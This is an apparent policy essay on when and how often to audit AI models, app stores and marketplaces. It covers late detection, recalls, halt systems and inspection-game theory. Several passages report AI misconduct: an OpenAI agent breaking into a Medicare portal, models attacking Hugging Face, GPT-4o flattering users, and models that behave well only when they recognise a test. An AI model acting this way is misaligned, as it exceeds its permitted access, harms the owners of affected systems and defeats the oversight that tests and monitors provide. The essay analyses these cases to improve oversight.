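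New York City's law allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The law doesn't name a change of model as a reason for a new audit. Suppose an employer's tool ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash and passed its audit on the day that model came out. The employer could have relied on the audit for ten months after Google began sending requests to a different model.

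California's SB 53, which covers large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones), has both schedules and triggers. Each developer explains in its own published framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Under the EU code, too, the developer judges first, even though it has the most to lose from a new assessment. Both rules therefore depend on how much change should require a new assessment, a question that Brundage and colleagues found unsettled.

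California doesn't require an outside audit, but Charnock and colleagues describe Illinois's SB 315 as requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Such an audit checks whether a developer has followed the law, including its duty to publish a safety framework, so a developer could pass even if its framework's requirements are too weak.

### The case for a strong check before release

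Supporters of a strong gate argue that bargaining power is greatest before release. A developer that wants to launch next week has good reason to answer an evaluator's questions, fix a fault or accept a limit on how people use the model. Once customers have built products on the model, withdrawing it hurts them too, and the developer can cite their losses as a reason to delay.

Some harms are also irreversible, such as revealing someone's medical records to a stranger. Srivastava treats any irreversible harm as high-consequence, even if it is only moderately severe, and doesn't lower that rating even when a safeguard exists. Full deployment has to wait until every claim connected with such a harm is resolved. Later monitoring could limit how many people suffer the harm but couldn't undo it for the first people affected.

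The argument is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes. Anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards. The developer can't add a filter to those copies or retire them, so if a trigger voids the audit a month later, the developer can do little except warn people. The check before publication is therefore the last one that can keep the model from people who would misuse it.

A gate at public release can still come too late. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, and Charnock and colleagues note that a model meant only for internal use may never face an evaluation tied to public release. Signs of trouble can also appear during training and later become hidden, so that a test of the finished model misses them. These are reasons to add earlier gates, before a new model gets access to the developer's own systems.

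On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed combining required tests with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A legal requirement to do so would be a gate. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

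How often such a gate would block a model depends on its threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a separate confidential draft from Anthropic that Politico obtained in October. The draft would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A biased hiring model would pass, so a gate of this kind leaves most ordinary auditing until after release.

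Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". One objection dates from Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

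Asking for legislation partly answers Karpf, since a government would then enforce the rules. But a company can benefit from a law as well as from a voluntary code. Anthropic could host evaluators and prepare risk assessments more easily than a new competitor could. The checks can still be useful, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leading developers to set the thresholds and choose the evaluators.

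For now, the evaluators depend on the developers' consent. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January. Anthropic has voluntarily committed to working with embedded evaluators and has begun doing so, but no American law would stop it from removing them.

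## Acting on a late detection

A company that keeps checking will sometimes find that an item it approved months ago is harmful. By then people may have installed it, copied it or built on it, and finding the harm helps them only if somebody can still remove the item or warn them.

### Security apps that could only warn

*A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021) measures what happens when the company that detects a harmful app can't remove it. It uses records from 11.7 million Android devices that ran NortonLifeLock's security app between January 2019 and February 2020. The 8.8 million detections that the abstract calls "daily" are the distinct app files detected over the whole 416 days.

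Android treats a third-party security product as an ordinary app, which can't delete other apps. Norton's product could therefore only warn users and leave them to uninstall the harmful app. On average, harmful apps stayed on a device for about 20 days after the first detection (the abstract gives 24). The study counted only apps that the product had detected at least twice on the same device, which excludes many that users removed right after the first warning. The average therefore probably overstates how long people take to respond.

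People responded much faster when they could see the harm. Apps from a family that showed fake FBI warnings lasted about half an hour on average, and apps from a family that locked the screen lasted about four hours. Apps from a family that antivirus engines label "datacollector" lasted 15 days. Many late detections involve harm that the user can't see, so warnings about them have to be more persuasive.

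The six largest app stores in the study seem to have removed more than 91% of their harmful apps. But these apps stayed on Google Play for an average of 77 days, and on other stores for 34. Shen and colleagues had no access to the stores' records, so they measured the time from when Norton first detected an app from a given store on any device to when a device last newly installed it. An app could have stayed in the store after that, so 77 days is a lower bound. Google may also have detected the apps later than Norton did, so the figure probably includes Google's delay in detecting them as well as its delay in removing them. The method may explain part of the difference between stores, because a store with more users offers more chances to observe a late installation.

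About 3,500 harmful apps appeared in a second store after disappearing from the first. One was in Oppo's store in early August 2019, moved to Vivo's later that month, and was on Google Play from September to January. Five devices in the study installed it from the first two stores, and 215 installed it from Google Play. The file's hash never changed, so if Oppo had removed the app as malicious and shared the hash, Google could have rejected it at upload.

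Backups also brought harmful apps back. Samsung's transfer tool copied about 14,000 of them to 35,557 new phones, where they stayed for 93 days on average.

Google has since strengthened Play Protect, its own scanner, which can disable or remove some harmful apps without waiting for the user. In October 2023 Play Protect began offering to scan unfamiliar apps from outside the Play store during installation. In August 2025 Google announced a plan to block apps from unverified developers by default on most Android phones, starting in four countries in September 2026. Shen and colleagues' figures predate these changes. Security apps from other companies still normally need the user to confirm a removal.

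### How far a recall reaches

| Item | What the operator can withdraw | Who it can tell | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message in a hosted mailbox | Every copy in mailboxes it runs | Each recipient | Forwarded and saved copies, stolen passwords |
| App in a store | New installations, and sometimes installed copies | Account holders who installed it | Apps on other stores and in backups |
| Model on its developer's servers | All further use | Customers with accounts | Past answers and actions |
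| Model or skill in a repository | New downloads from that site | Downloaders who logged in | Downloaded copies |
| Widely copied open weights | Its own copy | Whoever reads a public notice | Nearly everything |

A mail provider can take a message back without the recipient's help, as Microsoft's purge does. A developer that serves its own model can do something similar for every customer at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that had generally done well in pre-release tests. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the release and publicly explained why. Users didn't have to do anything, but the company couldn't retract advice people had already followed.

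ClawHub had less control over the five harmful skills that OpenClaw deleted after Unit 42's report. Unless ClawHub contacted them directly, people who had already installed one could learn of the problem only by coming across Unit 42's article or noticing that the skill was gone. Some of those skills led users to programs that steal data, so removing the skill wouldn't have been enough. Users also needed to know to check their computers and change their passwords.

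Deleting a repository is a poor way to warn its users. A program that downloads the model by name will fail with an error that doesn't explain the danger, and a program that has already stored a copy will keep using it. If the host frees the deleted name, an attacker could register it and supply a different model to programs that still request the old one. It is safer for the host to reserve the name and return a withdrawal notice with the affected hashes and advice on what to do.

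Even a quick withdrawal of open weights can fail. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 and took the weights down within about a day, explaining on social media that it had missed a required toxicity test. By then, other people had uploaded copies. Converting a model to another file format or compressing it changes its hash, so a list of bad hashes won't cover every copy. Finetuned versions may also inherit the original model's problem.

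The developer can still ask other hosts to remove copies and can warn the publishers of derived models. If the problem is a backdoor, the developer also has to decide whether to publish the trigger. If it does, people who run the model could block prompts that contain the trigger, but attackers could use it against anyone who hadn't heard the warning. Telling the large hosts and known users first, with a fixed date for publication, gives them time to act without keeping everyone else uninformed indefinitely.

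### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release, including isolating models during research and monitoring them when staff use them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that stops a model when something goes wrong. The system connects to every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. It halts the model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene.

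Deciding whether to halt an activity can take much longer than the halt itself. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), teams should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a warning is false. If a team used the full 30 minutes, the halt would account for only about 2% of the time from the warning to the stop. A quicker way to judge warnings could therefore save much more time than a faster halt.

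Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This is a sensible default for research, where an unnecessary halt mostly wastes time and money. It would be harder to justify for a model that a hospital relied on, because an outage of the safety system would also interrupt patients' care.

Halting an agent can't undo what it has already done to somebody else's computer, so the developer has to tell the owner. OpenAI was slow to do this after one of its agents broke into an Australian government website.

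### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of its public models. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

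| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

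The first 54 days were detection lag, which a faster halt system would not have shortened. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about a flaw that let outsiders run instructions on the server without a password, but Services Australia, which could fix it, had not been told. Any attacker who found the flaw could have used it during that time.

OpenAI explained that it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). That isn't a good reason to delay the first warning, because Services Australia didn't need the agent's full history to start repairing the portal. A few lines identifying the affected page and the method would have been enough, with the rest to follow. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia*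 (2026), it apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

The message also went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia didn't contact the company for details until 22 September. A developer can avoid some of this delay by phoning the organisation's security team and asking them to confirm that someone has read the warning. The recipient needs a rule for escalating a report that an AI agent has broken in, since staff may otherwise handle it as an ordinary bug report.

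Few rules covered notification. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the EU code OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event. That article, about an earlier incident on a German wiki, appeared on 5 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that by 16 September the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. New York's 72-hour deadline, which is due to take effect in January, applies to reports to the state, so somebody would still have to tell the owner of the affected system.

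### What must already be on record

OpenAI found the breach by searching old records after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. The search covered what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If the company had deleted those records after 30 days, the evidence from June would have been gone by August. The records also supported its statement to Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or that any access was continuing.

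A late detection raises several practical questions, and each needs a different record:

- The hash of every released version, with the dates on which it was available, identifies the affected copies.
- A record of which models people built from which others shows where a backdoor may have spread.
- Download records show whom to warn. A site that allows anonymous downloads won't have most of these names, though Hugging Face lets authors require users to log in and share their contact details first.
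- Logs of a model's answers and tool calls show what it did before anyone knew it was harmful.

Most of this takes little space. A site with 10 million downloads a day could store a 100-byte record of each in about 365 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Usage logs are much larger. A service that handles a billion requests a day and logs 4 kilobytes of text for each would collect about 1.5 petabytes a year, roughly 4,000 times as much. A large developer can afford that, but a small company running its own model may have to keep only a random sample, which would miss most rare incidents.

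Privacy is a stronger objection than storage. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' secrets, and a log that helps an investigator would also be valuable to a thief. The record of a break-in may contain the data that the agent took. Keeping only suspicious conversations would reduce the risk, but late detection concerns conversations that nobody found suspicious at the time. Developers can reasonably keep logs of internal training and evaluation runs, like those OpenAI searched, for longer, because most of them shouldn't contain customers' conversations.

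A developer can delete the full text of customers' logs after a fixed period but keep the model version, the time and the names of the tools used. An investigator could then find out which customers had used a faulty version with access to email, for example, but not what the model wrote. The deletion date should reflect how long detection usually takes, because a company that typically finds problems after two months gains little from keeping the full text for only one.

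Removing people's names also prevents an operator from contacting them. Shen and colleagues worked with anonymised device identifiers, which let them count infected phones but not trace the owners. An operator with only such records could instead send the hashes of withdrawn items to every user's software, which would check for them locally and show a warning if it found one. Norton's product does something similar when a phone is offline, using signatures stored on the device. Sending hashes protects privacy well, but it reaches only people whose software receives the list.

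### When the late verdict is wrong

The limits on security apps leave malware on people's phones, but they also protect innocent developers. At least four engines on VirusTotal flagged about 7 million of the 8.8 million app files in Norton's records. The other 1.8 million were not necessarily harmless, since companies have different policies on adware. But if Norton's product had been able to delete apps automatically, it could have removed many files that few other companies considered harmful.

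Some of these disputes are about what an app should be allowed to do, and a more accurate detector wouldn't settle them. Several security products flagged apps containing InMobi, an advertising library that had leaked sensitive user data. Shen and colleagues also counted InMobi as potentially harmful, though they noted that it was a preferred advertising partner of Google. A developer who appeals such a verdict needs to see the rule behind it as well as the scan result.

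Developers can also publish harmful code without knowing it. The document-scanning app CamScanner included another company's advertising software, which brought a Trojan into some versions. The app stayed on Google Play after the developer removed that software. The infected versions deserved a recall, but a permanent ban on the app would have punished its developer and users for a fault that had been fixed. Shen and colleagues suggest that stores show an app's past security incidents so that users can decide whether to trust it.

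Pausing new downloads is easy to reverse, so a host can do it on fairly weak evidence if the possible harm is serious. Disabling copies that people already use can break their work, so it should normally wait until a person has confirmed the verdict. The host should tell the publisher which version it blocked and why, and someone other than the original reviewer should hear any appeal.

If the appeal succeeds, the host should restore only the version of the item that the reviewer cleared, under its old name, and send a correction to everyone who received the warning. Even then, some users will have switched to a competitor and won't come back.

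This is why OpenAI's 30-minute rule would suit a marketplace badly. When OpenAI pauses its own research over a false alarm, it mostly disrupts its own work, and its staff are there to investigate. A marketplace would be disrupting outside publishers, some of whom would be asleep when the warning arrived. It could pause downloads at once for a suspected password stealer, but for most other problems it should give the publisher a few days to reply.

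## How often to check

An operator can shorten exposure by scanning more often, improving the detector, or removing harmful items faster. A small model with purely illustrative numbers helps compare the three.

A store holds 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first scan catches 900 of them. The other 100 stay available until the detector improves enough to recognise them, which takes 60 days on average. The operator scans the whole store again on fixed dates. An item can become recognisable at any point between two scans, so on average it waits half the interval for the next one:

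Exposure = time until the detector can recognise the item + half the re-scan interval + removal lag

| Re-scans | Scans a year | Days before removal starts | Total with a 77-day removal lag | Total with a 7-day removal lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 365 million | 60.5 | 137.5 | 67.5 |
| Monthly | 12 million | 75 | 152 | 82 |
| Yearly | 1 million | 242.5 | 319.5 | 249.5 |

Going from monthly to daily re-scans saves 14.5 days and takes about 353 million more scans a year. Shen and colleagues measured an average removal lag of 77 days for Google Play. Cutting that lag to 7 days saves 70 days and takes no extra scans. But an operator that re-scans only once a year should switch to monthly scans first, because that would save 167.5 days.

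No schedule in the table gets below 60 days, because the detector can't recognise the item before then, however often it runs. Only a better detector or a tip from somebody else can shorten that delay. If sharing reports with other companies halved it to 30 days, that would save about twice as much time as daily scans would.

The half-interval rule assumes that the operator scans everything on the same dates. Re-scanning each item on the anniversary of its arrival, which some operators would find more natural, is much worse for new items, because one that becomes recognisable after two months always waits another ten months for its scan. If an item has the same chance of becoming recognisable each day, with the same 60-day average, yearly anniversary scans find it an average of 366 days after it arrives.

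Scans timed from an item's arrival find it sooner on average when more of them come early. Five scans spread evenly over the first year find an item after an average of 104 days, compared with 94 days for scans at 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. The real advantage is probably larger, since half of the late detections in the 2021 VirusTotal data came within a week.

Popularity matters too, because an item that nobody opens does no harm. Suppose 10,000 items, 1% of the total, receive 90% of the downloads, and harmful items are as common among them as elsewhere. Scanning those items daily and the rest monthly takes about 15.5 million scans a year. That covers 90% of downloads with daily scanning, using less than a twentieth of the scans needed to check every item daily.

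### What false alarms cost

With a false positive rate of 0.01%, one scan of the store flags about 100 harmless items. If the same scan finds 50 harmful ones, one alert in three is right. The results of the next scan depend on why the detector made its mistakes.

Some errors recur with every scan. For example, a detector that wrongly treats files made with a certain compression tool as suspicious will keep flagging the same 100 harmless files. Once a reviewer clears them, the operator can suppress those alerts until a file or the detector changes, so a year of daily scans produces a total of about 100 false alarms.

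Other errors change from scan to scan, perhaps because the detector is a language model whose answers vary. In that case, daily scans produce about 36,500 false alarms a year. If the scans also find all 100 harmful items, only one alert in 366 is correct, compared with one in 13 for monthly scans. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing the daily scans' alerts would take more than 6,000 hours a year, or over three full-time jobs.

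Scanning only the flagged items again the next day takes little work and removes nearly all of the random errors, because a harmless item has just a 0.01% chance of a second flag. This adds a day to the exposure, while waiting for the next monthly scan to confirm a flag would add a month. Neither rescan helps with recurring errors, which need a person or a different kind of detector.

An operator who can put rough prices on scanning and on harm can calculate an interval. Let C be the cost of one scan of the store, a the number of missed harmful items that arrive each day, and h the harm that one of them does in a day. Scanning every T days costs C/T a day, and the harm from waiting for the next scan costs ahT/2 a day. The sum is lowest when

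T = √(2C/(ah))

Suppose a scan costs $1,000, 100 missed items arrive each year, and each does $10 of harm a day. The best interval is then 27 days. If every scan also produces 100 new false alarms that cost $5 each to review, the cost per scan, C, rises to $1,500 and the interval to 33 days. At the original $1,000 per scan, daily scans would make sense only if each item did about $7,300 of harm a day. The square root helps when the inputs are guesses, because an estimate of harm that is four times too high only halves the interval.

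### Why five scans are not five chances

If five detectors each catch 30% of harmful items and their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss an item is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so together they catch about 83%. One unchanging detector that scans the same files five times still catches 30%, because its results are the same each time.

A language-model reviewer can fall anywhere between these cases. Suppose it recognises half of all harmful items 60% of the time and never recognises the other half. A single run catches 30% of all harmful items, five runs catch 49%, and no number of runs will catch more than 50%.

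The single-run figure is the same in all three cases, so an operator can't use it to decide whether repeating the check is worthwhile. A simple test is to run the detector twice on items already known to be harmful and count those that both runs catch. Both runs catch 9% of the items if the runs are independent, 30% if they are identical, and 18% for the reviewer in the example. The test items need to resemble the ones the operator is missing, which is difficult to ensure.

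As with VirusTotal's engines, accepting a flag from any one of the five detectors also adds up their false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless items, a scan of the store flags about 500 harmless items, compared with 100 for a single detector.

A re-scan is valuable mainly when something has changed since the last one. If a vendor updates its detector once a month, daily scans of unchanged files find almost nothing that monthly scans would miss. Re-scanning when an update arrives is better than re-scanning on a fixed date, though a fixed schedule is still a useful backup in case the update notices stop.

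### When the attack ends first

The checking interval matters much more when attacks are short. In Lee and colleagues' study, the median phishing site lasted 5.46 hours after it was listed. If sites disappeared at a constant rate (exponential decay), the share remaining after t hours would be 2^(−t/5.46), or about 5% after a day.

Even a detector that recognised every site immediately would do badly on a nightly schedule. If attacks start evenly around the clock, a nightly check would find only 31% of them still running, while an hourly check would find 94%. The attacks that are missed finish before the next check. In the store, scanning 30 times as often helped little because most of the delay came from waiting for the detector to improve.

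Real phishing sites don't disappear at a constant rate, however. If they did, a median lifetime of 5.46 hours would mean an average of about 8 hours, but the measured average was 54. Only about one site in a million would last 4.5 days, but Lee and colleagues found that 16% of the sites Google detected and 11% of the sites it missed lasted longer than that. Overall, about 12% lasted more than 4.5 days, so at least that share must still have been up after one day, rather than the 5% expected at a constant rate.

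The long-lived sites lasted more than 11 days on average, so a site that reaches 4.5 days has about another week left. With exponential decay, an old site would have no more time left than a new one. It therefore makes sense to check very often on the first day and then less and less often, but to continue past 48 hours. The later checks take few resources because they cover only the sites still up.

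### Known dates

Unlike files, people and companies can change their behavior because a check is due. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors ran once every six days. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other five. Polluters cut back on monitored days, especially when their city was at risk of breaking the limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts.

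Checking more often doesn't necessarily prevent evasion. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on inspections of vendors who sold hake illegally. Vendors were about 3.5 times as likely to hide the fish where inspectors came often and on a predictable schedule as under any other arrangement. Frequent visits gave the vendors more chances to learn the pattern. Some vendors froze their fish instead, and in markets with predictable visits the share doing so rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second.

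If checks happen at fixed times, a developer could tighten its monitoring of AI agents for the week of an audit, and a skill's publisher could serve harmless content while a marketplace scans it. Fixed times are safe only if the evidence lasts until the next check. A yearly audit can catch something that happened eleven months earlier if the developer has kept complete logs and can't edit them.

### How likely a check has to be

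Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and somebody who may break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control studies in the 1960s. One of the first, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), considered an inspector allowed to examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests.

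The simplest version has one decision. Somebody gains g if they break a rule unnoticed and loses L if an inspector catches them. If they obey, they gain and lose nothing. The inspector checks with probability p and always recognises a violation. Breaking the rule is then worth

(1 − p)g − pL

on average. This is negative, so that obeying is better, when

p > g/(g + L)

If g is 1 and L is 19, p must exceed 5%. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition for arms control and a version of it for train tickets. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, a fare dodger saves €3 if not checked and loses an extra €57 if checked, so inspectors again need to check 5% of passengers.

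If a violation lasts one day and leaves no trace, a 5% chance of catching it requires a 5% probability of checking each day, or about 18 checks a year. Announcing 18 dates in advance would cost the same, but anyone could then break the rules safely on the other 347 days. If the violation leaves evidence for a week, an inspector has seven chances to find it, so a daily probability of 0.73% gives the same 5% chance of detection with fewer than three checks a year. Keeping logs therefore reduces the number of checks needed for deterrence, although the inspector may find the violation too late to prevent the harm.

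Poor detectors raise the threshold. If a check detects only 30% of violations, p has to exceed 16.7%, and if it detects fewer than 5%, even constant checking won't deter anyone. False alarms also raise the threshold, because they make obeying less attractive. If one in five checks of an innocent publisher led to the same penalty as a real violation, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 6.2%.

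A budget may be too small to reach the threshold everywhere. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 publishers and can check 30 a day. Spreading the checks evenly gives each publisher a 3% chance of being checked each day, which deters nobody if the threshold is 5%. Concentrating the checks on slightly fewer than 600 publishers, and telling them so, would deter all of those. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that intermittent periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and finds support for its theory in Belgian police data on traffic. A marketplace would have to choose carefully whom to leave out, since those publishers would have no reason to behave.

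### Random timing in practice

Choosing a fixed number of random dates isn't quite enough. If an auditor makes one visit a year and comes in March, the developer can relax until January. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out the auditor's best strategy in a generalisation of Dresher's game. With one visit, 12 months and a penalty 19 times the gain from a violation, the auditor should come in each of the first 11 months with a probability of 1/31 and save the visit for the last month with a probability of 20/31. Waiting is worthwhile because the visit deters violations in every month that it remains unused.

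It is usually simpler not to fix the total number of visits. The auditor can draw a random number each day to decide whether to visit, with the same chance however recent the last visit was. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) requires this "memoryless" property in a scheduling problem with an average of one inspection every five days. Because the total varies, the budget has to allow for years with more visits than average.

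The inspector also has to keep checking when everybody seems to behave. This is hard because checks that find nothing look like a waste of money. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who can commit to the random schedule does better than one who decides afresh each time. Under that commitment, the inspectee obeys while visits remain and breaks the rules once they run out. The commitment has to be believable, so von Stengel suggests a randomising device that others can verify. A company and its auditor could use a public lottery result, for example.

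Hiding a check also helps deter violations. Avenhaus considers a year with one extra check before a thorough inspection at the end. A violator gains more the longer the violation goes unnoticed, and faces a penalty when caught. If the extra check is error-free and the violator can see it happen, the best date is the middle of the year, and to deter the violator the penalty must be more than 50% of the gain from a full undetected year. If the violator can't see whether the check has happened, the inspector should pick a random date in the first 63% of the year, and a penalty of just over 37% of that gain is enough. A host that re-scans privately has the same advantage over a publisher.

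Purely random checks leave long gaps, though. With a 5% chance of a check each day, about one 30-day period in five has none. Such gaps are acceptable for deterrence because nobody knows in advance when they will occur, but they make random checks a poor way to learn whether something has gone wrong. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that wants both deterrence and information. The best policy is to review at regular intervals if information matters most, and to inspect randomly at a constant rate if incentives matter most. When both matter, the regulator leaves a firm alone for a fixed time after each inspection, inspects some of the firms when that time is up, and puts the rest in a pool for random checks. The regulator waits because a second inspection soon after the first would reveal little.

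### Where the theory fits AI models badly

These models describe publishers and developers fairly well, because both can lose money, customers or a licence. Applying them to an AI model itself is much more doubtful.

A model may have nothing that works like L. Its developer can retrain it or shut it down, but nobody knows how to measure whether a particular model treats that as a loss, or how large a loss. If L is zero, the threshold is 100%. Many failures also involve no choice. A model that gives bad medical advice because of poor training data will do so at the same rate whether or not anyone is checking. Random timing doesn't deter such failures, so the operator should choose the schedule that gives the most information about them.

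The games also assume that the inspectee can't tell a check is happening until it is too late to change course. Avenhaus describes how this assumption failed for train tickets in Munich. The city's fares and fines came close to satisfying the formula, yet in 1997 its treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

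An AI model that recognises tests is in the same position as those passengers. If it recognises seven checks in eight and behaves well in those, only one check in eight can catch it, and p has to exceed about 30% instead of 5%. If it recognises every check, checking more often doesn't help. Reviewing a random sample of the model's real work partly avoids this problem, because the work looks the same to the model whether or not someone will read it later.

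One model may run as thousands of copies that make the same decision in the same circumstances, so a weakness in the checks can cause failures everywhere at once. Deterrence also leaves some risk of a successful violation, which is acceptable for train fares. But if a single violation could do irreversible damage, the operator has to block the action in advance, for example by withholding the permissions it requires.

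### Schedules for common situations

The intervals below are starting points that an operator should adjust once it has measured its own lags and false alarms. Where the law sets a minimum frequency, such as a yearly bias audit, the operator must check at least that often.

| Situation | When to check | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Popular stored files | At upload, daily for the first three days, after 7, 30 and 90 days, and after each major detector update | Most late detections come early, and many people are exposed |
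| Rarely used stored files | At upload, at the next download, and in a scan of the whole store once a month to once a year | An unopened file does little harm |
| Links in messages | At delivery, at every click, and at least hourly on the first day; then daily, then weekly while the page is up | Most attacks are short, but a few last for weeks |
| Items that fetch content from elsewhere | Monitor connections all the time, and fetch the content at random times from addresses that the publisher won't recognise | The stored copy doesn't contain the harmful part |
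| AI model on a provider's servers | A few dozen saved prompts every day; the full audit after a version change or a clear shift in the answers | The provider may change the service without notice |
| Publisher or developer who could prepare for a visit | Random checks at a constant rate with no fixed total, plus a regular full review | Known dates invite temporary good behaviour |
| AI model that may recognise tests | Monitor real use all the time, and have people review a random sample of it | A clean test says little about ordinary use |
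| Open weights, or any action that nobody can undo | The most thorough check before release or before the action | Later checks can only limit the damage |
| Any store that takes weeks to remove a known harmful item | Keep the present schedule and speed up removal first | Extra scans would only lengthen the queue |
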